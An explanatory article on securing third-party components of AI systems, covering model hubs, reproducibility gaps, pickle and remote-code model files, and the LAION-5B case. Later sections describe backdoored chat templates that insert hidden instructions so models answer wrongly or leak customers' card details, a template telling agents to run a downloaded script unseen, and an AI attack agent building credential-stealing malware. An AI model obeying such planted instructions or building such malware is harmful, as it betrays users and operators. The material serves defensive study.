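# Supply-chain security for third-party components in AI systems

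## What parts of an AI system come from someone else?

An AI system is software that uses a trained model to produce text, predictions or decisions. Most organisations that run one took the model from one place and code libraries from several others, rented computers to run it on, and wrote the rest themselves. The AI supply chain is all the data, models, software, hardware and services from outside sources that go into building and running the system. Each part of the chain is a component. An integration is a working connection between the system and an outside component, such as an installed plug-in or a link to a model on someone else's computers.

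A supplier makes, hosts or distributes a component. The operator is the organisation that puts the AI system into use and is responsible for it. The European standard on the subject, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), uses the term "System Operator". An organisation can have more than one role. For example, a hospital that trains its own model and then installs it is both supplier and operator.

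In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a typical stack of 48 open-source projects, covering everything from data collection to serving a finished model. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. They also rely on 11,508 transitive packages, which a system uses only because another package needs them. The whole stack comes to about 392 million lines of code. An operator who only downloads a finished model needs a fraction of that, though probably a larger fraction than it would guess. Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that the protections used for ordinary software leave gaps in the verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability of AI supply chains.

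### The kinds of component

Guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued with agencies from seven other countries divides the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Adapters and agent tools fall within these categories but behave differently enough to need their own description.

Training data is the material a model learns from, such as web pages, labeled photographs, or a hospital's old scans. Third parties often handle it before it reaches the developer. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that when a data vendor changes its cleaning procedure, or a web-crawling service changes its rule for dropping duplicates, the change enters the next dataset without a new version number. Some systems also look up information in a store of documents while they run. These documents are separate from the model's weights,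 the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so someone can change the documents at any time without changing the model.

A pretrained model is one that someone else has trained and that the operator uses as it is or trains further. Developers share these models on model hubs, which are public sites for uploading and downloading them. The dominant hub, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*).

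Smaller files come with the models. A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces that a language model processes. An adapter is a small file of weights that an operator loads on top of a bigger model to adapt it to a task or a tone. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights. An operator who checks only the base weights would miss it.

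Libraries are ready-made code. PyTorch, for instance, does the arithmetic of training and running models. A gateway library gives a program one address from which it can reach models at many suppliers. This is convenient, but malicious code in a popular gateway ends up in the path of every request, as *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes.

Agent tools are code or instructions that let a model act on other systems, for example to read a calendar or send an email. Some come as "skills", which may be little more than a page of written instructions. Others are tool servers that the model calls while it works, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Some tools can also pull code out of internal repositories or even documents, and the operator who approved the tool may never have looked at what it fetches. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that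 participants at an industry meeting worried about such tools because they expand the supply chain in ways that are hard to see.

All of this runs on infrastructure, which includes servers, the graphics processors that do the calculations, their drivers and firmware, and usually a cloud company's services. Third-party services range from cloud data storage to a supplier that develops and manages the entire AI system, according to New Zealand NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the booklet version of the same joint guidance. A hosted model falls within that range. The supplier runs the model, and the operator's program uses it through an API, an interface between programs.

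### What a model file contains, and how one model becomes another

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), describes a model as a pairing of code and weights. The code, or architecture, specifies the calculations, which repeatedly multiply inputs by weights and pass the results on. The weights are numbers set during training, when a program repeatedly compares the model's answers with the right ones from the training data, measures the difference (the loss) and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

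To move a model to the computers that will use it, a developer serialises it, which means saving it from memory to a file. Some formats store only the weights, so the program that opens the file must supply the architecture. Others store both. Some formats can also contain ordinary program code, which may run when somebody opens the file. Whatever the format, nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, because there are far too many of them and a single weight means nothing by itself.

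Training a large model from scratch costs so much that developers often start from somebody else's and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model a little further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a version in which the developer freezes most of the weights and updates only those in the last few layers; other versions adjust all of them. Their example is a general image-recognition model that a developer fine-tunes on medical scans to pick out abnormalities in X-rays. The result is a new file with a new name and often a new author, but it still contains much of the old model. If the old model had a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour triggered only by a chosen signal in the input, the new one may have it too.

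Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, lists other ways to make a new model from an old one, including quantizing it (storing the weights at lower precision to shrink the file), merging it with other models, and training a new model on its outputs. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the resulting family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found sprawling lineages of very uneven size. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot that includes about three million recorded links between parent and child models. Models derived two or more times over account for only 7% of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). These figures depend on what uploaders chose to record, and uploaders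 make mistakes. Stalnaker found 675 models listed as their own parent.

Nguyen and colleagues traced one model through the supply chain, a small classifier that judges whether a text sounds positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and a security scanner has flagged its file as able to run arbitrary code when loaded. They found 594 references to it across 449 public code repositories. Other developers had fine-tuned 24 more models from it, some of which inherited the unsafe file format. It was also used by 82 live web applications on Hugging Face, whose users would have no particular reason to know that the classifier exists. Five repositories shipped it inside software packaged for production.

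### Downloading a model or calling one over an API

An operator who downloads a model holds the weights. The operator chooses which computers run the model and can keep the questions people type on those computers. The supplier cannot change or withdraw the stored copy, but the operator is responsible for noticing problems and replacing the file. If a program fetches the newest version from the hub every time it starts, whoever uploads there controls the updates. Pinning prevents this by fixing the system to one exact version, so that it cannot change unnoticed.

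With an API, the supplier keeps the weights, and the operator sends each input to the supplier's computers and gets back an output. The supplier also decides when the model changes, and Cesarano and Monperrus stress that it can replace the model behind the same address without asking anyone. Some suppliers offer versioned APIs, which let the operator name the version it wants. ETSI's standard suggests that developers offer these, along with early access for testing, to help operators cope with model changes, but this is a recommendation ("should") rather than a requirement ("shall"). Even with a versioned API, the supplier still holds the weights, and the operator has few ways to check that it is getting the version it named.

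A cloud company can combine the two arrangements by running a freely downloadable model for its customers. Anyone can obtain the weights, but the cloud company still chooses which copy its customers use, so the model counts as hosted for supply-chain purposes.

### An example: the museum's visitor assistant

An imaginary museum has a visitor assistant on its website. The assistant handles only public facts, such as when the museum opens, where the lifts are, and whether there is a tour on Sunday. A hosted model translates questions from other languages, a small model from a hub writes the answers, and a calendar tool looks up the day's hours. An open-source gateway library passes the requests along. The museum runs its part of the system on a server that also stores cloud access keys, the secret strings that programs use to log in to its cloud account.

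| Part | What it does | Where it comes from | Who controls updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | Writes the answers | A file from a model hub | The museum, if it pins the version |
| Gateway library | Passes requests to the models | An open-source project, plus the packages that project needs | The museum, if it pins the library and the packages beneath it |
| Translation model | Translates questions and answers | A supplier's computers, over an API | The supplier |
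| Calendar tool | Looks up hours and events | An outside developer of agent tools | The developer, unless the museum pins a version |
| Server | Runs the museum's share of the system and stores the cloud access keys | Outside makers of hardware and system software | The museum, for the updates its makers release |
| Opening hours and other facts | Supply the content of the answers | The museum itself | The museum |

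The table has no separate row for training data, though it shaped both of the models the museum depends on and the museum has seen none of it. The packages that the gateway library depends on could fill many more rows. The keys are a form of authority, not sensitive data in the sense of personal, confidential or classified information. They determine what a program that holds them can do, so knowing that the assistant's only information is the opening hours is not enough to judge how much harm it could cause.

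### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's *SEC*, the security entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines all three. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people and programs authorised to have it. Integrity means that assets stay accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised users can reach and use a thing when they want to. If the assistant tells visitors the museum is open when it is shut, it has an integrity problem, even though all the facts involved are public. If the translation supplier has an outage, foreign visitors have an availability problem.

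NIST (2025) applies confidentiality, integrity and availability to AI in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. An attack on integrity makes a model malfunction in the way the attacker wants, and an attack on availability stops people from getting timely and reliable service. Researchers usually call confidentiality "privacy", and the term covers leaks about the model itself, such as its weights, as well as leaks of training data. The catalogue covers deliberate attacks, but a careless update or a badly labelled dataset can produce the same wrong answers without an attacker.

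### Vulnerable components and malicious ones

That difference in intent also separates two kinds of bad component. In *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, Russ Cox, who led the development of the Go programming language, gives definitions for open-source software that also work for AI components. A supply-chain attack is the insertion of malicious code into trusted software before delivery. A supply-chain vulnerability is an exploitable weakness introduced by a third-party component, usually through an innocent mistake.

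In 2021 researchers discovered that Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, would download and run code from any web address if it logged text in a certain format. In the game Minecraft, an attacker could take control of the server by sending a chat message. That flaw was accidental, but someone deliberately planted a backdoor in what was then the latest release of the compression library xz. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it in March 2024 while investigating why the remote-login program on a Linux machine was using more processor time than usual.

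Installing the fixed version quickly is usually the right response to a vulnerability. But in the xz case, the new version carried the backdoor, so people who had been slow to update were safer.

The terms "vulnerable" and "malicious" overlap when applied to AI models. Nguyen and colleagues use the label "vulnerable" for all 16,977 models that their source database flags, and the categories include files containing malicious code and models with hidden backdoors. A flag gives an operator reason to suspect a file, but it is not by itself proof that anyone meant harm.

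### History: the SolarWinds attack

Supply-chain attacks on ordinary software are much older than the current AI industry. Normally, a developer writes code, a build system turns it into a finished program, a repository or update server publishes the program, and customers download it. An attacker can slip in a change at any of these stages or in an outside package used in the build. Customers then receive the altered program from the expected place, under the expected name.

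The best-known supply-chain attack before the spread of AI systems was on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company's own network in 2019, as early as January according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). According to GAO's earlier *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), the intruders first inserted harmless test code into Orion. From February 2020 they hid a backdoor in a file that later went into Orion's regular updates, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent out. That November, the security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems, which was traced to Orion.

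SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* reports that the company estimated the intruders went on to exploit fewer than 100 of them, and that nine federal agencies were compromised. The thousands of other customers received the same hidden code because they had kept their software up to date.

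## Why are AI supply chains harder to secure than those of ordinary software?

Software developers have several defences against an attack like the one on SolarWinds. They can rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result with the copy that customers receive. They can pin every package to a fixed version and go back to the old versions if an update causes trouble. Error messages often show which part broke, and a list of each program's packages shows which programs contain a faulty package. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, each of these defences fails for AI systems, and each failure accounts for one of the four gaps they describe.

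One reason AI supply chains are harder to secure than those of ordinary software is that people can't read a model's weights to find out what they do, as they can with training scripts, prompts and server settings. A team can compare two versions of a script to see what changed, but comparing two sets of weights shows only that some numbers differ.

### The size of the supply chain

Cesarano and Monperrus measured 48 open-source projects, which they chose by purpose rather than at random. They started with the jobs that an AI system needs software for, such as coordinating training runs, storing models and searching documents. They had a language model suggest projects for each job, and kept only those that a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, showed were used in production. Every job ended up with at least one project. They then pinned each project to a released version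 and used the standard package managers to find its direct and transitive dependencies.

The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and their transitive packages add another 309 million. An operator who deliberately chose every project would still have chosen only about a fifth of the code.

The count omits the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++. It also omits anything that a program loads only while it runs, such as a graphics driver, because the researchers could not see it. But the total is probably too high for a typical operator, since few would run software for every job on the list. Cesarano and Monperrus call their stack "representative rather than exhaustive".

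The measurement has a bigger weakness as evidence that AI is a special case, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not measure an ordinary system for comparison. Of the 82.6 million lines in the chosen projects, 51 million belong to shared software for tasks like packaging programs, collecting logs and monitoring servers, and an airline's booking system needs much of that too. The figures show that an AI system has a very large ordinary supply chain, but the case that AI is harder to secure depends on the four gaps.

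### Verifiability

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they have the same file. Some software projects also offer reproducible builds, where anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, names the operating systems Debian, Tails and NixOS among the projects that have put substantial effort into this. Published source code does not protect users if an intruder has tampered with the computer that turns it into a program. With a reproducible build, an outsider can repeat the process and compare hashes, and a mismatch is a sign of tampering.

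Training the same model twice does not normally produce the same weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the fours to 1,000 one at a time, it gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums into thousands of parts, and the order in which it combines them can vary from run to run and from chip to chip. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the differences compound over millions of training steps.

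A matching hash proves which model file an operator has, but not how it was made. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine an attacker who breaks into a supplier's training computers and produces a model with a backdoor. The unsuspecting supplier signs the file as usual. An auditor who repeats the training on clean computers gets different weights, but the difference is not evidence of an attack, because the weights would have differed without one.

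Hatta describes full reproducibility as "difficult but not impossible", and cites researchers who exactly reproduced six open-source models and a commercial one. Cesarano and Monperrus's description of training as "inherently non-reproducible" is therefore too strong. In September 2026, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn went further in *OPEN-1B*, releasing a language model with 1.6 billion weights and everything needed to check its training. They fixed the order of every sum, made different chips round in the same way, and put the training text in a sequence that stays the same however many computers share the work. An auditor can repeat any single training step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches the published one exactly. The whole run is too long for one such machine, so the plan is for many auditors to check some steps each.

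The guarantee made training about five times slower than it would have been with optimised standard software. Partly for this reason, Donaghy and colleagues used a tenth as much text as the developers of a comparable open model, and their model does worse on benchmarks. The slowdown may be shrinking. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) obtained identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips, although only over runs of 200 steps. In timing tests on AMD chips, their method made each training step between 12% and 61% longer at larger input sizes.

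The verifiability gap is therefore largely a matter of cost and habit, but it is still wide. Donaghy and colleagues describe their model as the first fully auditable open-source language model. An auditor also needs the training data, which many suppliers do not publish. Even with the data, an audit can only establish that the supplier trained the model as declared, so a model will still pass if the declared data includes a poisoned document.

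### Versioning

Many ordinary software projects have a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package the project uses. The package manager installs those versions and reports an error if two packages declare conflicting requirements. If an update goes wrong, the developer can restore the old lockfile and get the old system back.

The parts of an AI system depend on one another in ways that lockfiles do not record. An adapter, for example, needs the exact base model its developer trained it for. Cesarano and Monperrus write that loading it onto another version produces undefined behaviour, meaning that nobody can predict what will happen.

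Document search by meaning has a similar dependency on an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores these lists in an index. When somebody asks a question, the model turns it into a list too, and the system fetches the passages whose lists are closest.

Suppose the museum lets its assistant search the exhibit notes, and later switches to a better embedding model without rebuilding the index. Both models represent text as lists of numbers, but they don't use the numbers in the same way. If the old and new lists have different lengths, the search will probably fail with an error, and somebody will fix it. If the lengths match, the search will run, but a visitor who asks about Roman coins may get an unrelated passage. Cesarano and Monperrus found no dependency tool that enforces the match between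 an index and its embedding model. Prompts can go wrong in the same way, because developers often write them to suit how one particular model formats its answers.

Better tools could deal with much of this. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for the whole system that would record which adapter belongs to which base model and which index belongs to which embedding model. But an operator could not use it to judge whether a new model is safe to install. By convention, the version number of an ordinary package indicates whether an update is likely to break the programs that use it. Developers sometimes get this number wrong, but for a model no such number could be right for every operator, because an update may improve the answers to one operator's questions and worsen the answers to another's.

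A lockfile also cannot control a model that runs on the supplier's computers. The museum can go back to its old prompts and gateway library, but if the translation supplier has withdrawn the old model, the museum cannot restore the combination it tested. Versioned APIs let operators choose the version of a hosted model for as long as the supplier keeps that version running, although Cesarano and Monperrus write as though operators could never choose.

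### Observability

When an ordinary program has a mismatched part, it often crashes or displays an error message that helps the developer find the fault. An AI system is more likely to keep running and produce answers that look reasonable. The response times and error rates that operators usually monitor stay normal.

Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an assistant whose answers get worse over the same two weeks in which its operator rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, tightened the filter that blocks unsuitable answers, and edited the model's standing instructions. Any of these changes could be responsible. Unless the system records which version of each part produced each answer, the operator has no good way to tell which, and may not notice the problem until enough users complain.

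Cesarano and Monperrus suggest labelling every answer with the versions of the components that produced it, and monitoring for statistical shifts such as a rise in refusals. They wrote in April 2026 that mainstream software for running models did neither.

An operator who sees an AI system's answer change cannot assume that somebody changed the model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that identical weights, prompts and software can give different outputs on different graphics processors, or when the computer handles a different number of requests at once. This happens even if the system always picks the most probable next piece of text.

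Silent failures can be harder to test for in a language model than in ordinary software. A payroll program that rounds wrongly does not crash, and SolarWinds' customers used Orion for months without noticing the backdoor. But a developer can test the payroll program against the right answer for each employee. Many requests to a language model have no single right answer, so to find out whether the answers have got worse, an operator has to collect many of them, judge their quality, and repeat this after each update.

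### Traceability

When the Log4j flaw became public, operators with a complete list of their packages could search it for Log4j. Cesarano and Monperrus give two reasons why ordinary software is easy to trace. The more convincing one is that its build steps are repeatable, so anyone can check a declared list of components by building the program again. They also say that each file derives from a single parent, but this is hard to reconcile with the thousands of transitive packages in their own stack.

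Records for models are incomplete. A merged model has several parent models, each with its own ancestors, and a model trained on another's outputs descends from both that model and the data the developer used. People also compress or convert models to suit their hardware but keep the original name. Cesarano and Monperrus would like the records to include decisions too, such as the test score a model must reach before release, because a different threshold can change which model is released.

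The clearest example is LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion captioned images scraped from the web. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Cesarano and Monperrus report 1,008 validated instances. The full report, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), recommended that developers withdraw models trained on LAION-5B where feasible.

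Following that advice would have required knowing which models those were. No software linked the dataset to the models developers had trained on it, or to the models others had made from those. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, told Fortune (2023) that it had taken its datasets down to make sure they were safe before republishing them, but this did not change the models already in use.

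Even with a complete list of models, operators would have faced the harder problem of fixing them. An operator can replace a faulty version of Log4j in a program with a fixed one. But the abusive images influenced an image generator's weights during training, along with billions of other images, and nobody can delete that influence the way they would delete a file. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without those images, which few of the people who had built on such a model could afford.

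Suppliers also have reasons not to keep or share good records. Cesarano and Monperrus mention data licences that forbid disclosure, trade secrets, and suppliers' fear that disclosure will expose them to lawsuits. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) adds that when separate organisations collect the data, develop the model, build the application and run the servers, it is hard to tell who was responsible for a failure.

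Many operators say they have limited knowledge of what is in their AI supply chain. *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 white paper by the company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that 78% of workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, and that 28% said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the survey, and the paper gives no comparable figure for ordinary software, where visibility may also be poor.

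### What developers report

If the four gaps caused most of the trouble in practice, developers of AI projects would presumably complain about them a lot. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined developers' actual complaints. They collected 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from linked projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They trained a classifier to find posts about security, and it identified most of the 312,868 they counted. They then analysed a sample of 753 by hand, labelling every problem and proposed solution. About 13% of the classifier's posts that they checked were false alarms, which they left out of the analysis.

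| Theme | Problem labels | Solution labels | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 | A program crashes because it does not recognise a file type |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | 289 | A project relies on an old library with a known flaw |
| Model | 164 | 33 | A model produces empty output without end, and the service crashes |
| Data | 77 | 6 | A training dataset contains links to phishing sites |

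The software and tools themes account for 84% of the problem labels. The researchers used a broad definition of security that includes accidental crashes, and the largest group, with 325 labels, covers incompatibilities between files, frameworks and packages. Many security specialists would call these ordinary bugs, but without them the software and tools themes still make up about four fifths of the total.

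Models and data may have more security problems than the table shows, because developers can only report what they notice, and a crash is far easier to notice than a backdoor or a slow decline in the quality of answers. The sample also covers only open-source projects. The table does show that developers could suggest little when the problem lay in a model or its data. They usually worked around it, for example by rewording the prompt, and left the model unchanged. Official records would not have helped them much either. Nguyen and colleagues found that only 320 of the discussions, about one in a thousand, were linked to an entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

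### Differences of kind and of degree

Cesarano and Monperrus compare AI systems with ordinary software at its best, but much commercial software falls far short of that standard. It arrives as a closed binary, a file of machine instructions without the source code, so the buyer cannot rebuild it to check for tampering. None of the thousands of organisations that installed the compromised Orion update could have checked it this way. An online service that provides maps or takes card payments can also change overnight, and its customers cannot go back to last week's version, just as the museum cannot go back to last week's translation model.

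The attacks cited as warnings about AI are often of kinds that also affect ordinary software. Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre list five incidents from different layers of the supply chain: malware at the chip manufacturer TSMC, the SolarWinds attack, a malicious package that imitated a part of PyTorch, the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, and a compromised package for connecting agent tools. None of the five involved tampering with a model's weights or training data. Cesarano and Monperrus open their paper with four incidents, one of which was the compromise of a software package, the gateway library LiteLLM. Another involved model files that ran malicious code when loaded, which is an old technique applied to a new type of file.

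AI supply chains differ from those of ordinary software mostly in degree. AI systems have more parts that change without notice, more undeclared dependencies and worse records, and checking how a supplier made a component costs more. Better tools and stricter contracts could narrow all of these gaps, as they have for some ordinary software.

AI supply chains seem to differ in kind from those of ordinary software in two ways. First, training data cannot be removed from a finished model, as the LAION-5B case showed. Second, nobody can establish what a model will do by examining it. A closed binary is hard to read, but it consists of instructions, and a specialist with enough time can work out what a suspicious part does. Hatta writes that no user can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an attacker could alter some of the weights with little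 noticeable effect until the changes reach a critical point. Even an operator with the weights, the training data, the code and a perfect audit of every training step might not know how the model will respond to an untested input.

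## What can a downloaded model file do to the computer that loads it?

A downloaded model file can do harm as soon as it is opened, before anyone uses the model. Some files contain instructions that the computer runs while opening them, with the same permissions as the program that loads the model. If the museum's small language model came in such a file, whoever made the file could use it to copy the cloud access keys from the museum's server. Other files load normally but contain a small program that changes the model's input, or malware that something else has to start.

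### Pickle files

Python, the main programming language for AI, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects. An object can be simple, like a list of numbers, or have a structure the developer invented, like a network with 12 layers of different kinds. Pickle can save almost any object because a pickle file is a set of instructions for rebuilding the object. According to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), PyTorch puts pickle files inside a ZIP archive, and scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of model, also uses pickle.

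Python loads the file by following its instructions in order. Some instructions store a number or a piece of text in memory. Others make Python run a named function, a piece of code already on the computer, on those stored values. In a legitimate file, these functions create the model's layers, fill them with weights and return the finished model.

The file can name nearly any function that Python can find, including functions that start other programs. An attacker can add a few instructions that call one of these functions and leave the rest of the file unchanged. Python runs the extra instructions like any others, and the developer still gets a working model.

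In March 2026 someone uploaded such a file to Hugging Face, disguised as a Qwen2 language model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that when a program loaded the file, the computer connected to a server in Singapore and gave the attacker control with the victim's permissions. The file went undetected for three days, and Ali and Case report that it had 108 downloads by the time they found it.

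Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default blocked functions that it does not need to rebuild weights. Developers can switch this protection off, and some libraries that use pickle have no equivalent. Nguyen and colleagues note that the documentation of joblib, a popular saving tool built on pickle, only warns users never to load files from untrusted sources.

Formats other than pickle are also risky. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, can save a model as a graph of operations, and some of its legitimate operations read and write files. Nabeel and Starov, two researchers at Palo Alto Networks, warn in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) that attackers can misuse these operations and that the hubs' scanners miss some of the stealthier cases. The harmful operation may run only when the model makes its first prediction, so a file that loads without incident may still be unsafe.

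### Code beside the weights

A model with a new architecture may need code that the standard libraries do not have. The uploader can put Python files next to the weights, and the model's configuration file points the library to them. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs these files only if the developer turns on a setting called "trust remote code". Many legitimate models use this feature. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms.

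Once the setting is on, the uploader's code runs regardless of the weights' format. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog caught an AI agent exploiting this on 24 November 2026. The agent was ARTEX, an attack tool driven by a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Criminals were already using ARTEX agents to steal credentials and signing certificates, according to *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026). JFrog has not identified the person directing this agent.

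The agent published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama. The configuration file pointed to malicious Python code, and two pickle files contained the same code as a backup. The code collected passwords and access tokens from the computer and posted them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. A server that downloads models contacts Hugging Face anyway, so this traffic would not have stood out much.

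Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test, and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account released a second model that had custom code but no weights. It contained no pickle file for a scanner to flag, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

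ThreatRoundup's account suggests that a developer with current software and default settings would have been safe. PyTorch would have refused the pickle files, and Transformers would not have run the custom code. The agent used known techniques and mishandled its own test, but within hours it produced a second version that avoided one of the hub's main checks.

Sometimes the attacker relies on a person to run the code. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, May 2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI privacy tool. The copy had nearly the same description as the original, but included a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports suspicions that somebody inflated the figure to make the repository look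 trustworthy.

### Chat templates

A language model reads a conversation as one continuous piece of text, with markers that show who said what. Each family of models is trained on different markers, so a small program called a chat template puts the conversation into the right form before every reply. GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer, stores the template in the same file as the weights. People who download a GGUF file rarely look at the template.

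An attacker can therefore take a good model, add a few lines to its template and upload the result under a new name. Pillar Security described this attack publicly in July 2025, and *BadTemplate* (2026) is a separate study of it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest measurements. Its altered templates checked the user's latest message for a chosen phrase. If the phrase was there, the template inserted an extra instruction before the operator's own instructions, where the user could not see it. Otherwise, it produced the same text as the original template.

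Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. They gave each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, using the clean or altered template with or without the trigger phrase. The extra instruction in the altered template was to give plausible but wrong answers. Accuracy averaged 90% with the clean template and 15% with the altered template and the trigger phrase together. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when the question was what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model's answer changed from a priest, which is correct, to a doctor after the trigger.

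Some programs used to let templates run code on the computer. In 2024, a researcher reported such a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, and its developers fixed it by restricting what templates could do. That restriction does not stop the attack that Fogel and colleagues studied, because templates are meant to add text to a conversation.

Added text can still do damage if the model controls agent tools. Fogel and colleagues tested a poisoned model in a shopping agent that operates a web browser. In all four trials with the trigger, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 69% of triggered cases for one model, 61% for another and 19% for a third. The attack failed on the third model mostly by accident, because the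 model worked only on the user's task or reached the limit on its reasoning length.

The paper's claim that the attack bypassed every defence the researchers tried is slightly too strong. On another benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success rate for one model from 83% to 36%. But that defence also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks, which makes it impractical.

The researchers also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose scanners did not flag them, and then removed the models. They argue that poisoned templates should be easier to find than altered weights, since a template is readable text. An operator can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one the model's original developer published. But many organisations change templates for legitimate reasons, so a difference does not prove an attack.

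Early in 2026, there was little sign that anyone was using poisoned templates. Hodgkinson extracted the templates from about 156,000 GGUF files for the software company Splunk and reported the results in *Trust at Inference Time*. Most were duplicates, and none of the roughly 50 worth inspecting was malicious. Hodgkinson called poisoned templates a "plausible but currently unexploited risk".

### The Malspark scan

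*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the following day.

The two models from the account Mir2k each had a Windows trojan hidden at the end of the file. The first part of a GGUF file lists where each block of weights begins and ends. Loaders read only those blocks, so an attacker can add a program after the last one without affecting the model. The trojan could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency.

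Loaders ignore the extra bytes, so loading the model did not start the trojan. Instead, the attacker used the chat template to make the model begin every answer with a line of code. A user who pasted this line into the Windows command window would extract the trojan from the model file and run it.

Mir2k uploaded the two files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then replaced those templates with malicious ones on 26 November, so anyone who checked them before then would have found nothing wrong. An operator who pinned the original version would have had the hidden trojan but not the template that starts it, while a program that always fetched the newest version would have received both.

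The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. Whenever a message contained the words "What is", the template in its three models added a fake system instruction for agents with access to the Windows command line to download a script and run it out of sight. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

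The "2400+ Victims" in the title of Düzgün's report is misleading, because Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads. Some of those downloads were earlier versions without the trigger. Nobody knows how many computers were infected, if any.

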